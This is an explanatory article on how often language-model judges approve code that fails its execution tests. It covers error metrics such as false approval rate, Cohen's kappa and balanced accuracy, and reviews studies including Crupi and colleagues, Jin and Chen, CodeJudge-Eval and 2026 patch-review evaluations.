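# Language-model judges approving code that fails its execution tests

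## How a judge's verdict is compared with test results

A language-model judge of code is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, used to judge whether a program does what its description requires. It bases its verdict on the program's text, and usually nobody runs the program. Software teams use these verdicts in code review, and AI researchers use them to grade programs written by other models or to choose one program from several.

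Programs are unusually well suited to checking a judge because a computer can execute them. Researchers run the same program against a set of tests and compare the result with the judge's verdict. The comparison concerns functional correctness, which means that the program returns what its specification requires, regardless of its style or speed. The judge may have rejected a program that passes, which creates needless work. It may also have approved a program that fails, and when the verdict is used in place of the tests, no later step is guaranteed to catch the fault.

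### What the judge receives and returns

A judge receives a specification, a program and an instruction. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, gave their judges a plain-English description of the function, its signature (the line that names the function and its inputs) and a candidate implementation. In one version of the instruction, they asked for a rating of 0 (wrong) or 1 (correct), with a rationale. In another, they told the model to think step by step, then asked for a "Yes" or "No" in a second prompt. They left out reference solutions (programs known or believed to be correct) because a reviewer in practice would not have one.

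Instructions to the judge vary widely in length. With the simplest prompt in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), the model must answer "Does the code meet the requirement?" with only a yes or a no. The most detailed prompt gives the model the role of a senior software engineer and instructs it to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints. If the model answers "No", it must also justify the answer and provide a repaired program.

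Whatever the wording, researchers reduce the judge's reply to approve or reject, but some replies contain no usable verdict. Crupi and colleagues had two people check every extracted verdict by hand. With their best prompt, the small open model DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave no usable verdict on 22% of the Python functions, compared with fewer than 1% for GPT-4-turbo. An error rate for the smaller model therefore covers only the functions on which it gave a usable verdict.

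Scoring one program at a time is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the model gets two programs and chooses the better one. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes one such benchmark, CodeJudgeBench, which pairs a good response with a bad one. Some studies also ask the model for the probability that a program is correct, then measure how well these probabilities match the observed results, often using expected calibration error.

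A judge is useful mainly when there is no good test suite or no time to run it. Jin and Chen point out that many real code reviews have neither comprehensive tests nor a formal specification, so the reviewer must work from a plain-language requirement and the code. Writing tests takes labour, and benchmarks that depend on them tend to be small. Crupi and colleagues see a reliable judge as a way to evaluate code generators on far more problems. Running tests also takes time. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes test execution as an efficiency bottleneck in training coding agents, models that carry out long programming tasks in many steps. Some developers have turned to reward models that score an agent's work without running a hidden test suite.

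An older method that avoids running code measures how closely a program's text resembles a reference solution. Crupi and colleagues consider this a poor proxy for correctness, since two correct programs can look quite different.

### Unit tests and the benchmarks that supply them

A unit test calls a function with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite is a collection of such tests, and a program usually counts as passing only if it passes every test in the suite. Most studies of code judges take their problems from a few public benchmarks.

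*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), has about 1,000 crowd-sourced Python problems for beginners. Each comes with a short description, a reference solution and three tests, according to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025). QuixBugs contains 40 buggy programs in both Python and Java. *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark* (2018) traces the bugs to a contest in which developers had one minute to repair a single faulty line. *CoderEval* (2023) takes 230 Java functions from 10 open-source projects and 230 Python functions from 43, and checks candidates with the projects' own tests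 and some added ones. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) gathers problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, with about 17 tests each. It records each contest's date so that researchers can choose problems newer than a model's training data.

Passing a test suite is evidence that a program is correct but doesn't prove it, since the tests try only some of the possible inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, and the new tests caught a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original ones. A faulty test can also fail a correct program.

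### The two-by-two table

With two possible verdicts and two possible test outcomes, every judged program falls into one of four cells. Each letter is the number of programs in that cell.

| | Program passes its tests | Program fails its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge approves** | *a*: correct approval | *b*: false approval |
| **Judge rejects** | *c*: false rejection | *d*: correct rejection |

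The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- False approval rate = b / (b + d), the share of failing programs that the judge approves.
- False rejection rate = c / (a + c), the share of passing programs that the judge rejects.
- Failing share of approvals = b / (a + b), the share of approved programs that fail.
- Accuracy = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d), the share of all verdicts that match the test outcome.

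The false approval rate and the failing share of approvals have the same numerator and are easy to confuse. A developer needs the false approval rate to know how well a judge catches faults, and the failing share of approvals to decide whether to trust a program the judge has approved.

Papers differ in what they call a false positive. Crupi and colleagues, like Jin and Chen, treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so approving a faulty program is a false positive. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of customer-transaction agents rather than code, treats a detected defect as the positive, so a defect the judge misses is a false negative. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), HumanEval's "false-positive rate" refers to wrong programs that the benchmark's own tests accept, with no judge involved. In *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), Collot, Fraser and colleagues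 call the choice of positive class arbitrary and recommend measures that keep their meaning when the labels are swapped.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, compares the observed agreement with the agreement to be expected if verdicts and test outcomes had nothing to do with each other:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The term p_o is the observed agreement, which is the same number as accuracy. The term p_e is the chance agreement, and it comes from the totals alone:

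p_e = (share approved × share passing) + (share rejected × share failing)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

### One judge, two batches of programs

Suppose a judge approves 90% of programs that pass their tests and 20% of those that fail. Its false approval rate is 20% and its false rejection rate is 10%. It judges two batches of 1,000 programs. In the first, 300 programs pass their tests, as might happen when a weak model attempts hard problems. In the second, 800 pass.

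| | 300 of 1,000 pass | 800 of 1,000 pass |
|---|---|---|
| Passing programs approved | 270 | 720 |
| Passing programs rejected | 30 | 80 |
| Failing programs approved | 140 | 40 |
| Failing programs rejected | 560 | 160 |
| Failing share of approvals | 34% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The judge approves 410 programs in the batch where 300 pass, and 140 of those fail, about one in three. Where 800 pass it approves 760, of which 40 fail, about one in nineteen. Its error rates are identical in the two batches. What differs is the base rate, the share of candidates that pass to begin with: 700 failing programs give the judge many more chances to approve something broken than 200 do. (Real judges are less obliging than this one, and their error rates also move from one set of programs to another.)

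The same number of errors can look harmless or alarming depending on the denominator. The 140 false approvals are 20% of the failing programs, 34% of the approvals and 14% of all the programs the judge read. If a paper reports "false positives" as a percentage without naming the denominator, readers can't tell which of these rates it means.

For the batch with 300 passing programs, chance agreement is 0.41 × 0.30 + 0.59 × 0.70 = 0.536, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or about 0.63. For the batch with 800 passing, chance agreement is 0.76 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.656, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. On the verbal scale that Crupi and colleagues apply, both values count as "substantial" agreement (0.61 to 0.80), even though a third of the approved programs in the first of these batches fail their tests.

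### Why accuracy alone misleads

A judge that approves everything has a false approval rate of 100%, but its accuracy is 80% in the batch where 800 of 1,000 programs pass. If 950 passed, its accuracy would be 95%. Accuracy would then rank it above the invented judge, which catches four in five faults but would reach only 89.5%. Kappa does better because a judge that approves everything agrees with the tests exactly as often as chance predicts, so it scores 0 in every batch.

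Some real judges come close to this extreme. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B approved 82% of the passing Java functions and 79% of the failing ones, so its approval carried almost no information, and its kappa was 0.03. Much stronger and more recent models still show a gap between raw agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot conversations, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 with the reference labels and a kappa of 0.511.

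F1, another common summary, has a related weakness. With passing programs as the positive class, it equals 2a / (2a + b + c), which leaves out cell *d*, the faults that the judge caught. Collot and colleagues consider this disqualifying. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 for models that gave yes-or-no verdicts on a pool of HumanEval solutions, of which 1,560 passed and 904 failed. If passing programs are the paper's positive class, a judge that approved the entire pool would score 0.78.

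Kappa also depends on the base rate, although the two batches above don't show this because their kappas are so close. With the same error rates, the invented judge would score 0.70 if half the programs passed and only 0.39 if 95% did, so kappas from two benchmarks with different pass rates are not directly comparable. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) also object that kappa computes chance agreement from each rater's own totals, which adjusts away part of the difference between a lenient judge and its reference, something researchers want to measure. They switched to the related Scott's pi, which pools the totals. For the invented judge the switch hardly matters, since pi is 0.629 and kappa is 0.634 in the batch where 300 programs pass.

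Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passing programs approved and the share of failing programs rejected. It does not depend on the base rate, so in any batch the invented judge scores 0.85 and a judge that approves everything scores 0.5. They note that ordinary accuracy is suitable for pairwise judging because the labels are balanced by design.

Balanced accuracy gives both errors equal weight, which limits its usefulness for measuring false approval. A stricter judge that approves 80% of passing programs and 10% of failing ones also scores 0.85. In the batch with 300 passing programs, it would approve 240 of them and 70 failing ones, so 23% of its approvals would fail, compared with 34% for the more lenient judge. Someone more worried about broken code than extra work would prefer the stricter judge. Because a single score can't show this difference,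 it is best to report the two error rates separately, along with the base rate.

The share of programs that a judge approves is also a poor estimate of the share that pass. The invented judge approves 41% of the batch in which 30% pass and 76% of the batch in which 80% pass. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this is the general pattern. Raw approval flatters weak programmers and shortchanges strong ones, with a crossover point that depends on the two error rates (for the invented judge, two thirds passing). When both rates are known, a formula from 1978 by Rogan and Gladen undoes the distortion:

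estimated passing share = (share approved − false approval rate) / (1 − false approval rate − false rejection rate)

For the weaker batch this gives (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.30, the true figure. In practice, researchers must estimate the error rates from a sample with trusted labels, and a small sample gives a wide margin of error. The correction also doesn't work when the judge finds no faults. *Catching One in Five* describes a batch of transactions in which the judge flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula recovered none of them from the judge's count of zero.

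## Verdicts on programs that language models wrote

Crupi and colleagues had language models judge each other's code. Their study appeared in July 2025 and was presented in April 2026 at ICSE, a large software engineering conference. The judges were three sizes of DeepSeek Coder (1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters), three sizes of CodeLlama (7, 13 and 34 billion), GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. All eight first appeared in 2023, so the results come from an early generation of judges.

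Each model first wrote solutions to problems from CoderEval, the benchmark of functions from open-source projects. The researchers dropped the problems whose tests they couldn't trust, which left 184 in Java and 190 in Python. The models wrote 1,221 Java and 1,091 Python functions in total, since some produced no function for some problems. Adding the human-written solutions brought the totals to 1,405 and 1,281. Every model then judged all of these functions, including its own, and CoderEval's tests determined which ones were labeled correct.

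### Kappa under four prompts

The researchers tried two more prompts besides the rating with a rationale ("zero shot") and the two-step prompt ("chain of thought"). One asks for the rating alone, and the other is a "slow thinking" prompt from CodeJudge, an earlier judge that Tong and Zhang built on GPT-3.5.

The table gives Cohen's kappa between the verdicts and the test results, with Java before the slash and Python after it.

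| Judge | Zero shot | Rating alone | Chain of thought | Slow thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | −0.15 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.03 / −0.04 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.00 / −0.01 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.08 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.14 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| CodeLlama 7B | −0.01 / −0.02 | −0.06 / −0.04 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
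| CodeLlama 13B | 0.13 / −0.01 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.03 | 0.10 / 0.03 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 |

The highest kappa in the table is 0.21, which barely counts as "fair" agreement on the paper's verbal scale. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall. It did best with the chain-of-thought prompt, so Crupi and colleagues based their detailed results on that prompt. CodeLlama 34B also reached 0.21 in Java when it gave only a rating, but it fell to 0.06 with slow thinking.

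A judge shown only one function may lack information about the rest of the project, which could explain the poor agreement. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 80 Java and 58 Python functions that depend on nothing outside the standard library, and reached the same conclusions.

They also concluded that the choice of prompt made little difference. That may be true of kappa but not of false approvals. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, judged programs under two prompts. With a strict prompt, it approved none of the failing programs and only 10% of the passing ones. With a more balanced prompt, it approved 92% of the failing programs and 97% of the passing ones. It could hardly tell good code from bad under either prompt, but the change of prompt greatly increased its false approval rate.

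### What GPT-4-turbo's approval was worth

With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4-turbo gave these verdicts:

| | Passing functions approved | Failing functions approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| Python | 46% | 35% | 11 points |

The difference in the last column is Youden's index, or J. It is 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness and 100 points for a perfect one. A coin toss would approve half of the Java functions, whether they passed or failed. GPT-4-turbo also approved half of the failing functions, but it approved 22 more per hundred passing functions than a coin toss would.

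GPT-4-turbo was more reluctant to approve any code in Python, and it rejected more than half of the working functions. Its lower false approval rate there therefore doesn't show that it was better at finding faults.

The paper's other figures imply that about 41% of the Java functions passed their tests. At that rate, GPT-4-turbo approved roughly 830 of them, and about half of those failed, compared with 59% of all the Java functions. Its accuracy was also about 59%, which a judge could match by rejecting every function. In Python, the reported accuracy of 56% implies that about 47% of the functions passed and that nearly half of the approved ones failed.

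GPT-4-turbo did much better at spotting faults that the same researchers had deliberately put into correct functions. The mistakes that models make while writing code seem harder to spot.

### Whether judges underrate human code

Crupi and colleagues also asked whether judges favour some authors over others. For each judge and each author, they calculated a bias coefficient:

bias coefficient = (functions approved − functions passing) / functions judged

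In terms of the two-by-two table, this is (*b* − *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), or false approvals minus false rejections as a share of all functions. A positive value means the judge approves more of an author's functions than pass. A value of zero doesn't mean the judge is accurate. In the paper's example, a judge rejects five passing functions and approves five failing ones, so its coefficient is zero even though every verdict is wrong.

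In Java, the coefficients for model-written code were all zero or positive. GPT-4-turbo's ranged from 0.19 for functions by DeepSeek Coder 1.3B to 0.41 for its own. For human-written functions, all eight judges had negative coefficients, from −0.22 for CodeLlama 7B to −0.72 for GPT-3.5-turbo, with GPT-4-turbo at −0.47. The researchers concluded that judges systematically underestimate human-written code, perhaps because it is less natural to a language model.

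The coefficient can't support that conclusion by itself. The researchers kept a problem only if its human-written solution passed the tests, so the human set contained no failing functions that a judge could wrongly approve. That makes *b* zero, so the coefficient is the false rejection rate with a minus sign. It can't be positive, and it is zero only if the judge approves every human function. About two thirds of the model-written Java functions failed, so a judge had many chances to approve one wrongly.

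If GPT-4-turbo had approved 72% of passing functions and 50% of failing ones regardless of who wrote them, its coefficient would have been −0.28 for the human functions and about 0.25 for the model-written ones. The actual values were −0.47 and, on average, 0.28. Most of the gap between the two coefficients would have appeared without any preference based on authorship.

The paper's significance test has the same problem. For every judge, it found a "large" difference between how the judge treated its own code and how it treated human code, meaning an effect size (Cliff's delta) of at least 0.474. For yes-or-no verdicts, Cliff's delta is the difference between the two approval rates. But DeepSeek Coder 1.3B approved 75% of the human functions, so its approval rate for its own code could be at most 25 points higher, well short of the 47.4 points required. The test must have compared verdicts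 after subtracting the test outcomes, which reintroduces the selection effect.

A fairer test compares passing human functions with passing model-written ones. GPT-4-turbo approved 53% of the human functions. Since it approved 72% of all passing Java functions, it must have approved about 80% of the passing model-written ones. It therefore rejected correct human code more often than correct model-written code, but authorship may not be the reason. The human functions cover all 184 problems, while the passing model-written functions cover only problems that at least one model could solve, which are probably also easier to judge. Separating the effect of authorship from that of difficulty would require a comparison on problems that both a person and a model solved.

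GPT-4-turbo was also the only judge with a detectable preference for its own code. Its coefficient was 0.41 for its own Java functions and averaged 0.26 for those of the other seven models. The difference was statistically significant, but the paper classes its size as negligible. Still, a coefficient of 0.41 means that at least 41% of all the Java functions GPT-4-turbo wrote were faulty functions that it then approved.

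### CodeJudge-Eval

*CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines how well models understand code by having them predict what would happen when a program runs. This work is separate from the CodeJudge prompt above.

They started with 5,000 test problems from APPS, a collection that draws on programming sites such as Codeforces, LeetCode and Kattis. Sixteen language models wrote a Python solution to each problem. The researchers ran every test separately and recorded one of five results:

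- Accepted: the output is correct and arrives within two seconds.
- Wrong answer: the program finishes in time but its output is incorrect.
- Runtime error: the program crashes.
- Time limit exceeded: the program takes more than two seconds.
- Compilation error: the program fails Python's syntax check and never starts.

They then combined the results for each program into one of nine labels. One is for programs that pass every test, another is for compilation errors, and the other seven cover every combination of wrong answers, runtime errors and exceeded time limits. For example, a program that is wrong on one test and too slow on another has a different label from one that is only too slow. An intermediate version of the task merges the labels for mixed errors into one, which leaves six. The easiest version has three: accepted, compilation error, or some other error.

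To make the labels reliable, the researchers kept only problems with many tests, which left 457. For each problem they kept at most one program per label, chosen at random. The final set had 1,860 programs, fewer than 10% of them correct.

Accuracy is a poor guide because so few of the programs are correct. A judge that always answers "some other error" scores 81.2% on the three-label task. GPT-4o had the best accuracy at 84.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80.1%, below the constant answer. Zhao and colleagues preferred macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. On that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 50.8 out of 100, followed by GPT-4o with 38.2, and random guessing scored 25.7. On the nine-label task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best on both measures, with an accuracy of only 30.9% and a macro F1 of 19.1.

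These scores count false approvals together with other mistakes, such as confusing a crash with a syntax error. A judge that always answered "accepted" would get 9.6% accuracy on the three-label task. The weakest judges were Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters), which scored exactly 9.6%, and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, which scored 10.4%. Such scores would be expected if they accepted almost everything, but unreadable answers also counted as errors and may have lowered their scores.

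Showing the judge one worked example raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's macro F1 to 55.7 and GPT-4o's to 52.5. With two examples, GPT-4o's score fell to 26.6, well below its score with none. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the single example improved both models' results on the finer labels but lowered each model's score on the three-label task by more than 10 points.

Models that could solve a problem often failed to judge other models' solutions to it accurately. GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 120 of the problems but judged other models' solutions accurately for only 31 of those. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote correct programs for 119 and judged accurately for only 7 of them.

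### False approval rates from 2026

Three studies from the second half of 2026 report false approval rates for newer judges that scored one piece of model-written code at a time. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, small open models judged programs that Qwen3-1.7B had written for LiveCodeBench problems, and hidden tests determined whether each program counted as correct.

The other two studies use patches, which are sets of changes to an existing codebase. Both draw on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people screened for fairness. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) uses 250 of these issues and the patches that 35 versions of one coding agent submitted for them. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) had three Claude models review 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework, at several "effort" settings, which control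 how much work the model does before it answers.

| Judge | Study | Code judged | Failing code approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | *More Convincing, Not More Correct* | Contest programs | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | same | Contest programs | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | same | Contest programs | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | Li | Patches | 66% (median) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | same | Patches | 66% (median) |
| GPT-6 Sol | same | Patches | 40% (median) |
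| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Shen and colleagues | Patches with subtle faults | 78% at low effort, 51% at high |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | same | Patches with subtle faults | 65% at low effort, 49% at high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | same | Patches with subtle faults | 67% at low effort, 45% at high |

Most of these rates are no better than GPT-4-turbo's 50% in Java, but judges may still have improved, because a patch to a large project is harder to check than a single function and the faults in the Django patches were deliberately difficult.

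On the contest programs, which are closest to the setting that Crupi and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B was far more useful than GPT-4-turbo had been. It approved about 95% of the passing programs and about 26% of the failing ones, a difference of 69 points. Combining judges helped further, but 16% of the failing programs were still approved when Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B all had to agree.

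Other 2026 results are harder to interpret because F1 is a poor measure of false approval. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, the best judge of the HumanEval solutions was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, with an F1 of 0.895. A judge with that score could have approved anywhere from 0% to 40% of the failing solutions.

Li's main finding is that a judge's error rates depend on which agent wrote the code. Among failing patches for the same issue, judges were more likely to approve those from more capable agents. Perhaps more capable agents make subtler mistakes. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, where the rank correlation between capability and false approval averaged 0.94. This follow-up used the same 250 issues, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for new tasks.

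This weakens the Rogan–Gladen correction, which needs the judge's error rates. A developer might measure those rates on an old version of an agent and reuse them for a new one. When Li tried this, the error in the estimated difference between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The formula divides by J, so it enlarges any change in the judge's error rates. If J is 0.5, a 5-point shift in the approval rate caused by the judge alone becomes a 10-point error.

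Shen and colleagues studied patches that pass a benchmark's ordinary tests but are wrong, mostly because they fail a stricter set. A reviewer would need to catch these faults after the usual tests had run. The Claude models had an advantage over the other judges in the table because they could run the code and write their own tests, though they did not see the tests that decided the labels.

Across three effort settings, the three models approved faulty patches in 290 of 495 cases (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). The 59% may overstate the problem, because for 32 of the 55 faulty patches the issue may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so approval could have been reasonable.

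The researchers found that the stricter tests reject about 17% of Django patches that pass the ordinary ones. If a reviewer with these combined error rates screened such patches, about 11% of those it approved would still be wrong.

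## Verdicts on paired correct and deliberately broken programs

A paired design lets researchers control how many programs fail and how hard the faults are to see, which they can't do when models write the programs. They take a specification and a correct program, then put a fault into a copy. For example, if a function that finds the largest number in a list contains the comparison "x > best", the broken copy might contain "x < best". The judge sees the specification with one of the two programs at a time, and should approve the correct program and reject the broken one.

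Half of the programs are broken, so a judge can't reach a high accuracy by approving or rejecting everything. The rates of approving broken programs and rejecting correct ones are measured on the same tasks, so a difference between them can't come from one group having harder specifications. However, faults inserted on purpose may not resemble the mistakes that people and models make.

### Five judges on more than 700 tasks

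In March 2026, Jin and Chen published results for five judges tested on pairs of correct and broken programs for more than 700 Python tasks. The 164 HumanEval pairs came from HumanEval-X-Bugs, an existing set that adds a broken version of each reference solution. QuixBugs comes with corrected versions of its faulty programs. For MBPP, they took faulty code from another collection and completed any partial programs with the rest of the correct solution. They labelled each program correct or broken by its place in the pair rather than by running tests.

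The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each judged every program under three prompts. The direct prompt allowed only a yes or a no. The second prompt also required a short explanation, and the full prompt required both an explanation and, if the answer was no, a repaired program.

The table gives the results for the first two prompts. Each cell shows the false approval rate before the slash and the false rejection rate after it, both in percent.

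| Judge | Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 2.4 / 26.2 | 3.7 / 35.9 | 10.9 / 35.0 |
| | With explanation | 0.0 / 58.5 | 0.0 / 74.1 | 5.0 / 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Direct | 8.5 / 25.6 | 10.3 / 34.7 | 22.5 / 25.0 |
| | With explanation | 7.3 / 23.2 | 11.1 / 35.1 | 22.5 / 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Direct | 2.4 / 26.2 | 6.6 / 58.5 | 5.0 / 40.0 |
| | With explanation | 1.2 / 34.1 | 6.9 / 55.7 | 2.5 / 40.0 |
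| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 17.1 / 57.3 | 3.6 / 74.7 | 27.5 / 52.5 |
| | With explanation | 6.7 / 86.6 | 0.4 / 91.9 | 5.0 / 87.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Direct | 6.7 / 35.9 | 5.3 / 60.9 | 40.0 / 40.0 |
| | With explanation | 14.6 / 31.1 | 7.1 / 47.8 | 40.0 / 32.5 |

With the direct prompt, false rejection was far more common than false approval on HumanEval and MBPP. GPT-4o approved 4 of the 164 broken HumanEval programs and rejected 43 of the correct ones. GPT-4-turbo showed the reverse pattern on model-written Java functions, approving half of the failing code.

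With the direct prompt, Llama 3.1 8B approved only 3.6% of the broken MBPP programs, slightly fewer than GPT-4o. It also approved only about 25% of the correct ones, so the low figure mostly reflects how rarely it approved any code.

QuixBugs was the hardest benchmark for most judges. Mistral Small approved 24 of the 40 correct programs and 16 of the 40 broken ones, so 40% of the programs it approved were faulty. These rates are imprecise because the set is so small. The 95% confidence interval for 16 approvals out of 40 runs from about 26% to 55%. GPT-4o's figure of 10.9% must also contain a small error, since each program counts for 2.5 percentage points and 10.9 is not a multiple of 2.5.

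### Asking for explanations and fixes

The longer prompts made GPT-4o much stricter. On MBPP, its false approvals fell from 19 with the direct prompt to none when it also had to explain its verdict, and they stayed near zero with the full prompt. Its false rejections rose from 184 with the direct prompt to 451 with the full prompt. A developer who switched from the direct prompt to the full one would avoid at most 19 false approvals but get 267 more false rejections.

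This extra strictness made GPT-4o a worse judge if false approvals and false rejections matter equally. On HumanEval, its Youden's index fell from 71 points with the direct prompt to 42 with an explanation and 27 with the full prompt. It already made so few false approvals that being stricter could help very little.

An explanation alone didn't have this effect on every judge. Gemini's error rates hardly changed, and Mistral Small became more lenient on HumanEval and MBPP. But with the full prompt, all five judges rejected more correct programs on all three benchmarks than they did with the direct prompt. False approvals fell in every case except Llama on QuixBugs, where they rose from 27.5% to 30%, a difference of one program.

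Jin and Chen regard these results as evidence against the common belief that explanations improve a model's reasoning. But both longer prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't influence it. The results therefore don't show what happens when the judge reasons before it decides. They do show that a judge becomes stricter when the prompt also asks for an explanation or a fix, perhaps because a request for a fix suggests that the code needs one.

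Whether a judge gives its explanation before or after its verdict can greatly affect its accuracy. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), three judges of hardware designs were more accurate when they gave the explanation first. Asking them for a more careful explanation after the verdict did not improve their accuracy.

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, had already tried a "behavioural comparison" prompt that puts the analysis first. The judge summarises what the program should do, describes what the code does, and then compares the two point by point. With this prompt, GPT-4o recognised 85% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 52% with the direct prompt. On QuixBugs, its score rose from 62.5% to 90%. The other judges gained less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on HumanEval stayed at 78%, and Gemini 2.0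 Flash's score on MBPP fell from 66.5% to 62.5%.

That experiment, from August 2025, used only correct programs. A judge that approved everything would have scored 100%, so the improvement could reflect better judgement or just more leniency. The baseline is also uncertain, because GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval programs with the direct prompt in 2025 but only 26% in the 2026 paper.

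### Running the judge's proposed fix

To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen used the repaired programs that judges wrote under the full prompt. If a judge rejects a program that was correct all along, its "repair" often behaves exactly like the original. Their filter checks for this by running both versions on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests written by GPT-4o. It then handles four cases:

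- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the repair was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to an approval.
- If the original passes and the repair fails, the judge has broken a working program, and the filter again changes the verdict to an approval.
- If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail the additional tests, the filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and lets the judge try again up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If this doesn't settle the matter, the rejection stands.

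The table gives the five judges' average error rates under the full prompt. The paper reports the false-rejection averages, and the false-approval averages are calculated from its figures for each judge.

| Benchmark | False rejection before → after | False approval before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

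The filter removed more than half of the false rejections on every benchmark. It can't reduce false approvals because it examines only rejected programs, and it adds a few when broken programs pass the available tests. On QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow, four of the five judges each wrongly approved one more program with the filter.

These gains depend on the filter running the benchmark's own tests, which the judge was supposed to work without. Anyone who has those tests could run them on the original program and skip the judge. Without them, the filter would have only the tests that GPT-4o wrote, and the experiment doesn't measure how well those work alone.

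The "before" figures also differ from the paper's earlier results for the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate on HumanEval was 36% in the main experiment and 46% here, and Llama's false approval rate on QuixBugs was 30% and 17.5%, respectively. The paper doesn't explain the differences. If they come from variation between runs, small differences between prompts or judges in the first table may not mean much.

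### Mutated and equivalent versions of the same code

A judge might reject a broken program because it found the fault, or because the altered code looked odd. To distinguish these explanations, Crupi and colleagues added a third program to each pair, which they had altered without changing its behaviour.

The experiment started with 332 functions (236 Java and 96 Python) that passed their tests and that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had approved. For each function, a tool called Universalmutator made small changes to the text of the code, and one of the resulting "mutants" was picked at random.

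They made the equivalent version by hand, using the first suitable change from a fixed list:

1. Replace a for loop with a while loop, or the reverse.
2. Swap the two branches of an if statement, adjusting the condition.
3. Swap two statements that don't depend on each other.
4. Reverse the meaning of a true-or-false variable wherever it appears.
5. Rename a local variable.
6. Add code that has no effect.

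Both judges then assessed the mutant and the equivalent version. Ideally, a judge would reject every mutant and approve every equivalent version.

| Judge | Language | Mutants rejected | Equivalent versions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Java | at least 88% | 21% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python | 97% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Java | at least 88% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Python | at least 88% | 54% |

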